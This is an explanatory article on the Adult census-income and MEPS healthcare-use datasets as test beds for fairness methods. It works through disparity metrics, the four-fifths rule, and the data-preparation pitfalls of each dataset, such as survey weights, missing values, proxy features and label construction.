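# Gender and racial bias in income and healthcare-use prediction: the Adult and MEPS datasets as tests of fairness methods

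## What a fairness test bed is and how disparity is measured

A fairness test bed is a dataset with a fixed prediction task, a known outcome for every person and a record of the group each person belongs to. Adult and MEPS are two public examples, both drawn from surveys of the US population. To test a method meant to make predictive models treat groups more equally, a researcher trains an ordinary model on the dataset, measures how differently it treats men and women (or white and non-white people), applies the method, and measures again.

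Adult consists of census survey records on individuals, including their age, education, occupation and marital status. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Papers usually trace the dataset to a 1996 article by the computer scientist Ron Kohavi. Fairness studies often use it to compare men with women, though the records also include race.

MEPS is the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, in which a US government agency asks households about their health, insurance and use of medical care. Fairness researchers use the data to predict whether a person will be a heavy user of care, defined as having a total of ten or more medical visits, inpatient nights and home health visits in a year. They usually compare white and non-white people. The imagined application is a programme that offers extra help to patients who are predicted to use a lot of care.

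Adult and MEPS both record each person's group, such as sex or race, which many working systems do not. To find out whether a model overlooks more high-earning women than high-earning men, a researcher needs to know each person's group, true outcome and predicted outcome. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents an open-source toolkit from IBM that requires every dataset to include the group membership of each record alongside the inputs and the outcome. At its release, the toolkit could load seven popular datasets, including Adult and three versions of MEPS.

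In most real applications, labels for sex or race are expensive to obtain, if they exist at all, according to *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021). The paper's method can train without these labels by estimating each person's group from the confidence of a deliberately biased model. But the researchers still needed the recorded sex in Adult and race in MEPS to show that the method had narrowed any gap.

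### The parts of the prediction task

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that researchers use to group people and compare how a model treats each group. The favourable label is the outcome counted as an advantage: income above $50,000 in Adult, high use of care in MEPS. Toolkits call the group that receives the favourable label more often the "privileged group" and the group compared with it the "unprivileged group". A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label in the data is favourable.

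The classifiers discussed here give each person a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the person has the favourable label. A decision threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5, someone who scores 0.52 gets a favourable prediction and someone who scores 0.48 does not. Changing the threshold can change nearly every measure described below, even if the model is not retrained, so a disparity figure means little unless the threshold is known.

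Most classifiers of this kind learn by minimising cross-entropy. For one person the loss is

loss = −log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to that person's true label. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the truth a probability of 0.9 pays 0.11, one that gave it 0.5 pays 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 pays 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of this penalty over all the records as small as possible. The formula has no term for sex or race.

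Mitigation methods, which reduce disparity, can act at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing changes the training objective, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the cross-entropy. Post-processing changes the decisions made from the trained model's scores but leaves the model unchanged. Bellamy and colleagues point out that this makes it easy to apply to an existing classifier.

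### The measures, worked through one example

The toolkit's first release came with more than 71 metrics for detecting bias. A handful of them do most of the work on Adult and MEPS, and all of these come from the same counts. Take an invented model for the income task, tested on 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Truly earn above $50,000 | 300 | 110 |
| Flagged by the model as earning above $50,000 | 250 | 60 |
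| Flagged rightly (true positives) | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged wrongly (false positives) | 50 | 10 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Rightly not flagged (true negatives) | 650 | 880 |

Three rates summarise each column. The selection rate (SR) is the share of the whole group that the model flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share flagged among those who actually have the favourable label, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among those who do not. Below, u stands for the unprivileged group (here, women) and p for the privileged group (men).

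Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates, whatever the true outcomes. Researchers measure the departure from it in two ways:

demographic parity difference = SR(u) − SR(p) = 0.06 − 0.25 = −0.19

demographic parity ratio = SR(u) / SR(p) = 0.06 / 0.25 = 0.24

Many papers and toolkits call the ratio "disparate impact". The difference and the ratio can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the true labels, the difference between women and men is 0.11 − 0.30 = −0.19, the same as in the model's predictions, so by this measure the model has reproduced the gap in the data. The ratio of the true base rates is 0.37, so by the ratio the model has made the disparity considerably worse. Both calculations are correct, but the ratio is very sensitive when both rates are small, so readers should notice when a paper reports only one of the two measures.

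Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly have the favourable label and asks whether the model finds them equally often:

equal opportunity difference = TPR(u) − TPR(p) = 50/110 − 200/300 = 0.45 − 0.67 = −0.21

The model correctly identifies two thirds of the high-earning men but fewer than half of the high-earning women. This is a stronger objection to the model than the parity gap, because pointing out that fewer women earn above $50,000 does not answer it. But the rate for women comes from only 110 people, and the equal opportunity difference of −0.21 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11, compared with about ±0.03 for the parity difference. A method that changes the equal opportunity difference by a few hundredths on a test set of this size may have had no real effect.

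Equalised odds adds a second condition, that false positive rates be equal too. In the example they are 50/700, or 0.07, for men and 10/890, or 0.01, for women, a gap of −0.06. Because the label is an advantage, a false positive is an undeserved benefit, and men receive it more often. Equalised odds is thus a pair of conditions and has no single number of its own. Researchers usually make one by averaging:

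average odds difference = ½ × {[TPR(u) − TPR(p)] + [FPR(u) − FPR(p)]} = ½ × (−0.21 − 0.06) = −0.14

Du and colleagues add the two gaps without halving the sum, which would give −0.27 here. Anyone comparing papers has to check whether each one reports the sum or the average. The −0.210 they report for an ordinarily trained network on MEPS corresponds to an average odds difference of about −0.105.

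Disparity measures need a measure of quality beside them, since a model that flags nobody treats everyone the same. Plain accuracy serves badly. The example model is right about 1,780 of the 2,000 people, or 89%, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 1,590 of them, or 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two true classes equal say:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TPR + TNR)

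The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of people without the favourable label whom the model does not flag. Across both groups, the model has a TPR of 0.61 and a TNR of 0.96, so its balanced accuracy is 0.79, compared with 0.50 for the model that flags nobody. Plain accuracy is also misleading when comparing the groups. It is 85% for men and 93% for women, which makes the model seem to serve women better, but accuracy is higher for women because "no" is the right answer for most of them.

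These are all measures of group fairness. Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment, requires a measure of how similar two people are. Tests on Adult and MEPS assess individual fairness less often.

### Why the measures cannot all be satisfied

Calibration is another such property. A score is calibrated if, among people given a score of p, a share p has the favourable label. The example contains decisions and no scores, but it allows a roughly similar check. Of the people the model flagged, 80% of the men and 83% of the women earn above $50,000. A flag is therefore about equally reliable for both sexes, which is the first point a defender of the model would make.

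If a mitigation method gave women exactly the men's true and false positive rates, equalised odds would hold perfectly, and the model would flag about 73 of the 110 high-earning women and about 64 of the other 890. Only 54% of those 137 flags would be correct, against 80% for men, and the parity ratio would still be only 0.55. Full demographic parity would require flagging 250 women when only 110 earn above the line, so at least 140 of those flags would be errors.

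The fairness measures conflict because base rates differ between groups, and no method can remove the conflict. Bellamy and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that a model cannot meet all the competing definitions of fairness at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. In both Adult and MEPS, base rates differ between groups and prediction is far from perfect. So a claim that a method "makes the model fair" on either dataset is incomplete without the measure used.

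### The four-fifths convention

Papers and tutorials often treat 0.8 as the minimum acceptable parity ratio. The number comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which cover how employers may use tests and other methods to choose staff. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", the agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

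The rule was never as strict a cutoff as its use in machine learning suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), smaller differences may also constitute adverse impact. Even when the ratio is low, an employer can defend a proven disparity by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm. A table of benchmark results has no equivalent of the employer's defense or the complainant's reply.

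In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC guidelines are unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its Office of Legal Counsel argues that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of an employer's likely intent, and so press employers to take race into account. The opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review explains in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026). The National Law Review also reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to rescind the guidelines. Code that uses the 0.8 cut-off is unaffected, but a paper that still justifies it as "the legal standard" is relying on a rule of thumb that its own enforcers no longer support.

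The cut-off also fits the income task poorly. The guidelines concern an employer choosing among applicants, whereas a model trained on Adult estimates what people already earn. In the worked example, a model that made no errors would flag the 300 men and 110 women who earn above $50,000, score 0.37 and fail. A model that flagged 250 men would have to flag at least 200 women to pass, and at least 90 of those women would earn $50,000 or less.

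The toolkit ratio always divides by the privileged group's rate, so it can exceed 1 if a method overcorrects, unlike the legal ratio, which always divides by the highest rate. Some test code therefore reports 1 − min(r, 1/r), where r is the ratio, with a target below 0.2. The example model scores 0.76.

### Gaps that cancel

The average odds difference adds two signed gaps, so a negative gap and a positive gap offset each other, which is easy to miss in a results table.

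If the model in the example wrongly flagged 252 of the 890 women who are not high earners, instead of 10, its false positive rate for women would rise from 0.01 to 0.28. It would still find 50 of the 110 high-earning women, and its predictions for men would not change.

| | First model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| True positive gap | −0.21 | −0.21 |
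| False positive gap | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| Average odds difference | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.71 |

High-earning women are no better off, because the model still misses 60 of them, and five out of six women it flags are now flagged wrongly. Yet the average odds difference is now zero, and the parity ratio passes the four-fifths test in both directions (1/1.21 is 0.83). In the table, only the two separate gaps and the fall in balanced accuracy indicate a problem.

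The sum that Du and colleagues use has the same flaw because it also keeps the signs. This would matter more if a method trained on such a sum directly, since adding false positives for the unprivileged group would then improve the score. Taking absolute values before averaging fixes the problem, and the altered model then scores 0.21, worse than the first model's 0.14. Reporting the true positive gap and the false positive gap side by side also works, and shows which group each gap favours.

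## Preparing the Adult income data

Adult was first used to test classifiers, years before anyone used it to study fairness. Barry Becker, who worked on data mining at the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted the records from what the documentation calls the "1994 Census database". He and his colleague Ron Kohavi donated them to a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, on 30 April 1996, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for *Adult* (1996).

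Kohavi wanted larger datasets than most studies of the time used. In his 1996 paper, *Scaling up the accuracy of Naive-Bayes classifiers*, he argued that naive Bayes, a simple classifier that assumes the inputs are independent of one another once the label is known, falls behind decision trees on some larger databases. He proposed a hybrid of the two, NBTree. The University of Toronto's notes on *The Adult dataset* list NBTree's test error on Adult as 14.10%, against 16.12% for naive Bayes and 15.54% for the decision-tree program C4.5. Predicting that nobody earned more than $50,000 would have been wrong about 25% of the time. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) date the earliest fairness paper they could find on Adult to 2009.

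Becker kept only the records of people who were over 16, worked more than zero hours a week, had an adjusted gross income above $100 and had a survey weight above 1. A survey weight is the number of people in the population that one respondent represents. Adult therefore covers only people in work and leaves out women with no paid job, however well off their households are.

### Tracing the records to their source

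The phrase "1994 Census database" does not identify a source, because the US Census Bureau publishes several surveys. Ding and colleagues started with the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, because of a hint in the documentation of a related dataset. The survey has an annual supplement with extra questions, and the 1994 supplement contained more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's 15 columns (14 features and the label).

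For each column in turn, the researchers searched for plausible survey variables, translated the survey's codes into Adult's by hand, and looked for the nearest match to every Adult row. They accepted a variable only if every row had an exact counterpart that also agreed on all the variables accepted earlier. This test became stricter with each column, so a wrong variable was unlikely to pass. Thirteen columns matched exactly. Country of birth matched after the researchers recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", though they could not establish why this was needed. They found no exact match for the survey weight.

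"Retiring Adult" reconstructs the Adult dataset without the fnlwgt weight, so it omits one of the four conditions Becker used to select records. The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult. It also gives each person's income in dollars, while Adult records only whether income is above $50,000, so researchers can change the threshold and retrain their models.

Adult's label came from adjusted gross income, according to the donors' notes for a related dataset, reproduced in OpenML's *Census-Income* entry. The notes add that the related dataset's label, based on total personal income, may behave differently. Adjusted gross income is income from all taxable sources minus items such as retirement contributions and alimony. Instead of asking respondents for this figure, the Census Bureau estimated it with a model that simulates tax returns, according to IPUMS CPS, an archive of the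 survey. For 1992 to 2010, the archive's entry for the original variable, *UH_AGI_A1*, gives the value as that of the head of the tax filing unit.

For a married couple who file jointly, the income label may describe the household. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), a study of misleading comparisons in databases, concludes for this reason that Adult "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination". This is a serious problem for studying pay but a smaller one for comparing mitigation methods, which can narrow a gap in this label as in any other. Still, some of the "high-earning women" whom a model fails to identify may be women with high-earning husbands.

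### The 14 features

| Group | Columns | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | age, sex, race, native-country | Female; Asian-Pac-Islander; Mexico |
| Education | education, education-num | HS-grad; Bachelors; Doctorate |
| Work | workclass, occupation, hours-per-week | Federal-gov; Exec-managerial; 40 |
| Household | marital-status, relationship | Never-married; Husband; Own-child |
| Investments | capital-gain, capital-loss | 0; 99,999 |
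| Survey design | fnlwgt | a survey weight |

Two columns hold the same information about education. "Education" has 16 named levels, and "education-num" numbers them from 1 (preschool) to 16 (doctorate). A linear model given both will divide the effect of schooling between them, which makes its predictions harder to explain. Using only the number is compact, but a linear model then treats the step from ninth to tenth grade as mattering as much as the step from a bachelor's degree to a master's. Using only the names avoids that assumption but loses the order of the levels.

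Capital gains and losses are zero for more than nine people in ten, but a few gains are very large. In the related dataset, which includes children and people out of work, gains average $432 with a standard deviation of $4,671. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Census Bureau capped the recorded values at $99,999 to keep rich respondents from being identifiable. Like the label, both columns come from the tax model. Taxable gains also count towards adjusted gross income, so the gains column gives a model part of what it is meant to predict, and a very large gain nearly determines the label on its own.

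The "relationship" column gives a person's place in the household, and two of its six values, "Husband" and "Wife", reveal sex. That makes it a proxy feature, an input that reveals a protected attribute. Marital status has a weaker link to sex, since Adult contains more married men than married women, but it matters a great deal to the income gap. *Bias in OLAP Queries* scored the columns by how far each accounts for the income difference between men and women, and marital status got 0.58 and education 0.13.

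The column "fnlwgt" (short for "final weight") is the survey weight. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists it as a feature, so code that loads every feature will feed it to the model as if it described the person. The donors of the related dataset said that analysts must use its weight column to draw conclusions about the population, but that classifiers should not use it. The Census Bureau adjusts these weights until the survey's totals agree with population estimates for each state and for combinations of age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. The weight therefore reflects how the survey sampled a place and a demographic group, and may carry a little information about the protected attributes.

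Even the scale of the weight column is uncertain. The values average about 190,000, so the 48,842 people in the data would represent more than nine billion people. The column probably has two implied decimal places, which would make the average about 1,900, close to the average of 1,740 in the related dataset. Fabris and colleagues describe the column's precise meaning as unclear.

### Incomplete rows

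Adult comes as a training file and a test file, which the donors made by a random split of two thirds to one third.

| | Training file | Test file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 32,561 | 16,281 | 48,842 |
| Rows with a missing value | 2,399 | 1,221 | 3,620 |
| Complete rows | 30,162 | 15,060 | 45,222 |

In the full data, 23.93% of people have incomes above $50,000. The share is 24.78% among complete rows, which implies that it is only about 13% among incomplete rows. Deleting the incomplete rows therefore removes a group that is poorer than average.

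Only three columns have missing values. Workclass and occupation are each missing for about 6% of people, usually the same people, and native-country is missing for about 2%. *Missing the missing values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2021) used a standard statistical test and rejected the hypothesis that the values are missing completely at random.

The files mark missing values with a question mark, so a program that reads the mark as ordinary text will find nothing missing. PyTorch Frame's source code for its Adult loader lists a missing-value ratio of 0.0% for the training file, while MaRDI's *adult-census* (2014), a catalogue entry for the same data, lists 4,262 missing values in that file.

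A researcher can delete the incomplete rows, delete the three columns with missing values, treat "unknown" as a separate category, or fill in a plausible value (imputation). Deleting the rows is simple and is the default in several fairness toolkits, including IBM's. But a working system would also have to make decisions about people with incomplete records.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They set aside a random quarter of Adult as a test set, including incomplete rows, and trained a decision tree that can handle missing values on different selections of the remaining rows. They repeated this 100 times. The gaps below are the men's rate of favourable predictions minus the women's, and the white rate minus the non-white rate.

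| Rows used for training | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8504 | 0.1868 | 0.0876 |
| Complete only | 0.8502 | 0.1885 | 0.0881 |
| Incomplete only | 0.8264 | 0.1643 | 0.0768 |
| Complete only, cut to the number of incomplete rows | 0.8284 | 0.1959 | 0.0888 |

Deleting the incomplete rows, as is usual, widened the gap between the sexes by 0.0017. This is far less than the spread of about 0.007 between repetitions, so the deletion did no detectable harm for this tree and this measure. Deleting the three columns instead and keeping all the rows also had little effect. Accuracy fell to 0.8467, and the gap was 0.1854.

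The incomplete rows differ from the complete ones. A decision tree trained only on incomplete rows had a smaller gap than one trained on the same number of complete rows. In the true labels, the gap by sex is 0.1117 among incomplete rows and 0.1989 among complete ones. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the incomplete rows "fairer" and ask why everyone throws them away.

That description depends on measuring the gap as a difference, which tends to be small when few people of either sex earn more than $50,000. If men make up between half and two thirds of the incomplete rows, the demographic parity ratio in those rows is between about 0.34 and 0.41. The ratio is about 0.37 in Adult as a whole, where 11% of women and 30% of men earn more than $50,000. Measured by the ratio, the incomplete rows may be no fairer than the rest.

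Martínez-Plumed and colleagues replaced each missing value in a categorical column with the column's most common value, then trained six kinds of classifier on Adult and five other datasets. This imputation generally gave higher accuracy than deletion but also tended to give larger gaps between groups. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, often gained accuracy without the larger gap.

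Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, removed values from three datasets popular in fairness research. This could have a pronounced effect on fairness when the chance of a value being missing depended on other recorded information. Deleting incomplete rows or filling in the most common value could give fairer results than filling in a value from similar records, but often lowered accuracy. Only 7.4% of rows in Adult are incomplete, so any of these methods can change a model only a little. Deleting those rows is defensible for comparison with earlier papers, while an "unknown" category is better for imitating a working system.

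### The remaining choices

The best default is to remove the survey weight, fnlwgt, from the model's inputs. TorchUncertainty's Adult loader does this on the grounds that the column is not predictive. The only good reason to keep it as an input is to reproduce an older result exactly. Researchers who want population estimates can still use it outside the model to weight the records when computing rates, but those estimates would describe only working people over 16 because Becker's filters still apply.

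**Encoding.** Most classifiers require numeric input, so researchers usually replace each categorical column with a yes/no column for each of its values (one-hot encoding). Adult's eight categorical columns have 99 documented values, of which 41 are countries or territories, many with very few people in the dataset. Merging the rare ones makes the model less able to memorise individuals, but it also groups people who have little in common.

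Numerical columns need similar scales if the model is a neural network or a regularised regression. Otherwise capital gains, which run to 99,999, can outweigh years of schooling, which run to 16. Decision trees don't need this step because they use only the order of the values. Taking the logarithm of one plus the value makes extreme gains and losses less extreme and keeps zeros at zero. The researcher should calculate averages and fill-in values from the training rows only, because using the test rows leaks information about the people used to evaluate the model.

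Researchers need sex and race to measure disparities, but whether to include them as model inputs is a separate decision. Leaving them out matches the many systems that do not record them, but the values "Husband" and "Wife" in the "relationship" column still reveal sex. Removing that column eliminates the most obvious proxy, though marital status, occupation and working hours remain as weaker ones. Keeping sex and race as inputs makes it easier to inspect how the model uses them, and some mitigation methods require them. A test of whether a method can handle proxies should keep the proxies in the data.

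Using the donors' training and test split lets researchers compare their results with other papers on the same 16,281 test rows, or 15,060 after deleting rows with missing values. However, a single split doesn't show how much a result depends on which rows are in the test set, so repeated random splits are useful for measuring that variation. In the decision-tree experiment above, the gap by sex moved by about 0.007 from one split to another, so an improvement of 0.005 on a single split is weak evidence for a method. With either approach, researchers should tune decision thresholds and fairness penalties on rows held back from the training data and use the test rows only for the final evaluation.

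Row counts are a quick way to check how researchers prepared the data. A total of 45,222 means that they deleted incomplete rows, and 32,561 usually means that they used only the training file, perhaps splitting it again. Ding and colleagues report splitting their 49,531 rows into 32,094 for training and 13,755 for testing, which adds up to only 45,849. The difference of 3,682 is close to Adult's 3,620 incomplete rows, so they probably deleted incomplete rows too, though they do not mention this when describing the split.

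## Preparing the MEPS healthcare data

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, has run MEPS since 1996. Fairness researchers use the survey's Household Component, which is based on interviews with families. It covers civilians living outside institutions, which leaves out nursing home residents, prisoners and the armed forces. Another component surveys employers about the insurance they offer, but its files are not public, according to AHRQ's *Survey Background*.

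Each year AHRQ selects a new sample of households, called a panel, from those that took part in the previous year's National Health Interview Survey. Interviewers question each household five times over two calendar years, so two panels overlap in any given year. The newer panel is in rounds 1 to 3 and the older one is in rounds 3 to 5, with round 3 running across the turn of the year.

One member of the household usually answers for everyone, according to AHRQ's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2026). The agency's contractors then telephone a sample of the doctors, hospitals and pharmacies the household named, mainly to correct or fill in the spending figures. The visit counts used in fairness research therefore probably depend a good deal on how well one person remembers the whole household's appointments.

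### The survey in 2026

The survey is still running. AHRQ's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in March, reports that recent samples averaged about 10,350 households a year and lists the main interview at 87 minutes. AHRQ plans mostly small changes for autumn 2026. It is rewording 24 questions in the main interview, revising a questionnaire on preventive care, and dropping two supplements, one on diabetes and one on the financial burden of care.

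The newest full-year file covers 2024 and has 1,615 variables on 19,140 people from panels 28 and 29, as described in AHRQ's *MEPS HC 256 2024 Full Year Consolidated Data File* (2026), released in August. A file that follows panel 28 through both of its years, 2023 and 2024, came out in September, according to the *Federal Survey Data Release Schedule* kept by SHADAC, a health data centre at the University of Minnesota.

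The standard fairness benchmark uses MEPS data from 2015 and 2016. The loader in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit supports only panels 19, 20 and 21 for those years, according to the toolkit's documentation. Users must accept the survey's terms, which forbid any attempt to identify respondents.

### The toolkit's three panels

| | Panel 19 | Panel 20 | Panel 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews began | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
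| AHRQ file | HC-181 | HC-181 | HC-192 |
| Year of the data used | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 |
| Rounds in that year | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| People after preparation | 15,830 | 17,570 | 15,675 |

Panels 19 and 20 cover different households in the same year, so training on panel 19 and testing on panel 20 shows whether a result holds for other people. Testing on panel 21 instead shows whether it holds for other people a year later. Non-white people are about half as likely as white people to have the favourable label in panels 19 and 21 (ratios of 0.49 and 0.48), but the gap is smaller in panel 20 (0.55).

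Many researchers split a single panel at random, which can leave too few heavy users of care in the test set to measure bias precisely. A fifth of panel 19, for example, is 3,166 people, of whom only about 540 are heavy users. Even if half of those were white and half non-white, the equal opportunity difference would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08.

The other drawback is that the survey covers whole households. The 2024 file averages more than two people per family, and a random split will put some members of a family in the training set and others in the test set. Relatives often share an income and an insurer, and usually the same person answered for all of them, so test results may be better than they would be for people unrelated to anyone in the training set. The prepared data no longer contain household identifiers, so a researcher who wants to keep families together has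 to go back to AHRQ's files, which is harder than testing on a different panel.

### From the survey file to 138 columns

The toolkit keeps 41 features from each panel. The grouping below follows their content.

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and work | 9 | age, sex, race, region, marital status, employment |
| Diagnoses and symptoms | 16 | high blood pressure, stroke, cancer, diabetes, joint pain |
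| Self-rated health | 6 | general health, mental health, psychological distress |
| Limitations | 6 | walking, social activity, memory, hearing, sight |
| Pregnancy and smoking | 2 | currently smokes |
| Money and insurance | 2 | poverty category; private, public or no insurance |

Thirty-six of these features are categorical, and one-hot encoding turns them into 133 yes/no columns. Age, race and three numerical health scores stay as single columns, for a total of 138. Poverty category roughly measures family income relative to need, in five levels from poor to high income. A model trained on MEPS can therefore pick up differences in wealth as well as health.

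Some variable names end in two digits that identify the interview round. In "DFHEAR42", a question about hearing, the 42 means the answer came from round 4 of the older panel or round 2 of the newer one. The toolkit removes the ending from many other names, so "RTHLTH53" (general health in round 5 or round 3) becomes "RTHLTH".

#### Negative codes

MEPS uses negative numbers to mark missing values. The code −1 means "inapplicable", which applies when the interviewer had no reason to ask the question. In the 2024 file, −7 means that the respondent refused to answer, −8 that the respondent did not know or that the answer is missing for another reason, and −15 that AHRQ could not compute the value. The codes have changed over the years, so anyone using an older file should check the codebook for that file.

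The toolkit treats −1, the code for "inapplicable", as a separate category. Twenty-eight of the 36 categorical features have a −1 column. None has a column for a refusal or an unknown answer, because the toolkit deletes the records of people with those codes. Keeping −1 is sensible because it carries information. The survey asks about most diagnoses only for adults, so a −1 for high blood pressure usually means the person is a child. Asthma, which the survey asks about at every age, has no −1 column.

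The three numerical scores come from a questionnaire that only adults complete, and the toolkit leaves them as numbers. A child's physical health score is therefore −1, on a scale where adults average about 50 and higher is better, so a linear model treats it as extremely poor health. The model can partly correct for this error because other columns identify children, but it is safer to replace the −1 with a typical adult score and add a yes/no column for "no score". Decision trees are less affected because they can split off the negative values.

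#### Deleted rows and extra columns

Preparation reduces panel 19 from 16,578 people to 15,830, a loss of 4.5%, according to IBM's *Source code for lale.lib.aif360.datasets* (2021), part of a Python library that loads the same data. The ratio of base rates hardly changes, from 0.496 to 0.490. However, the deleted people may be unusual, because the toolkit takes region and age from the last interview of the year and deletes anyone without them. That probably removes many people who died or moved into a nursing home during the year, who are likely to have been heavy users of care.

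The IBM library also offers an unprepared version of panel 19 with 1,825 columns. Its code removes only the five counts that make up the label, and AHRQ's full-year files also record spending by type of care. A model given a person's spending on office visits and hospital stays can infer the label almost directly. Researchers who want more than the toolkit's 41 features should choose them by hand. An unusually accurate result on MEPS is a reason to check which columns the model used.

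### Building the utilisation total

The label starts as a sum of five counts for the year. Take an invented woman of 58 with diabetes:

| Type of care in 2015 | Survey variable | Her count |
|---|---|---|
| Office visits | OBTOTV15 | 5 |
| Hospital outpatient visits | OPTOTV15 | 1 |
| Emergency room visits | ERTOT15 | 1 |
| Nights in hospital | IPNGTD15 | 2 |
| Home health visits | HHTOTD15 | 0 |
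| Utilisation | | 9 |

The code then replaces the total with 1 if it is 10 or more and with 0 otherwise. This woman gets a 0, but one more check-up would have given her a 1 with no change in her health.

Each unit counts equally, so a night in intensive care adds as much as a short office visit. A man whose only care all year is a ten-night hospital stay has a total of 10 and counts as a high user, as does someone who goes to ten physiotherapy sessions for a sore knee. A person with three serious chronic conditions who sees a specialist every two months has a total of 6 and counts as a low user. The total excludes dental visits and prescriptions.

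About 17% of people in each panel have a total of 10 or more. Ten is roughly the average, and few people reach it because a small number of very heavy users raise it. Some totals also cover less than a full year. The total for a baby born into a surveyed household in October, for example, covers only three months.

The benchmark predicts healthcare use, which may or may not measure a patient's need for care. A reader who skims the IBM code could easily think it predicts spending, because the code first stores total use in a column called TOTEXP15, the survey's name for total spending in 2015, and only later renames the column UTILIZATION.

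### The person weight

Every person in the file has a survey weight. In the 2024 file, 18,683 people have a positive weight and together represent roughly 330 million people, an average of close to 18,000 each. The other 457 have a weight of zero, usually because they belong to a participating family but do not qualify for a weight themselves. AHRQ states that users must weight the data to produce national estimates.

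Weights matter more in the toolkit's panels than in recent ones. From 2006 until 2016, the National Health Interview Survey sampled extra Black, Hispanic and Asian households, and MEPS takes its households from that survey a year later. *Sample Designs of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey Household Component* (Chowdhury, Machlin and Gwet, 2019) dates the second MEPS sample design to 2007–2016, which includes the start of all three panels. As a result, non-white people make up a larger share of the panels' rows than of the population.

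The toolkit stores the weight (PERWT15F for 2015) apart from the features. This avoids the problem with Adult, where the weight appears in the list of inputs. Code can then pass it to the training procedure, which minimises a weighted average of the cross-entropy:

loss = Σ wᵢ × (−log pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is person i's weight, and pᵢ is again the probability given to the true label. The toolkit also uses the weights to compute fairness measures.

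An invented sample of 1,000 people illustrates what happens when code ignores them:

| | White | Non-white | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| High users in the sample | 100 | 72 | 172 |
| Average weight | 15,000 | 6,000 | 9,600 |
| People represented | 6.0 million | 3.6 million | 9.6 million |
| Rate of high use, unweighted | 25% | 12% | 17.2% |
| Rate of high use, weighted | 25% | 12% | 20.1% |

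The ratio between the groups is 0.48 with or without weights because this example assumes that high and low users of the same race have the same average weight. In real data their average weights differ, so weighting would change the ratio somewhat. The effect on training is larger, because non-white people contribute 60% of the unweighted loss but only 37.5% of the weighted loss. Training without weights therefore puts more emphasis on fitting them well. Ignoring the weights can thus change a disparity before anyone applies a mitigation method.

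Weighting also makes results less certain, since a few people with large weights can dominate the estimates. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 826 for the 1,000 people in the example. This makes margins of error about 10% wider than they would be with 1,000 equally weighted people.

Researchers can easily lose the weights by accident. The IBM library returns only features and labels, and a researcher who exports the toolkit's data to another program may also leave the weights out. Using or omitting the weights is defensible when comparing methods, as long as every method gets the same treatment and the paper reports the choice. Researchers do need the weights to make claims about Americans in general. The full-year file divides the population total between two panels, so one panel's weights add up to only part of the population. This affects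 totals but not rates.

### Why the task is not clearly a forecast

To help patients early, the imagined care programme would need information from before the period of care, but in the toolkit's version the features and the label come from the same year. The utilisation total counts visits from January to December, and the general health ratings and many of the limitations come from the last interview covering that year.

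Suppose a healthy man has a heart attack in March and spends eleven nights in hospital. By the last interview he has a heart attack diagnosis, rates his health as poor and has trouble walking. The model uses all three facts to "predict" that he was a high user in a year that is already over, whereas a real programme scoring him in January would have had data describing a healthy man.

Many of the features, including age, sex and long-standing diabetes, would have been the same in January, so the task is partly forecasting and partly recognising a year of high healthcare use after the fact. This matters little when researchers compare mitigation methods on the same data, but it probably makes the accuracy figures too optimistic for the care programme that papers use to motivate the task.

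### Other MEPS tasks

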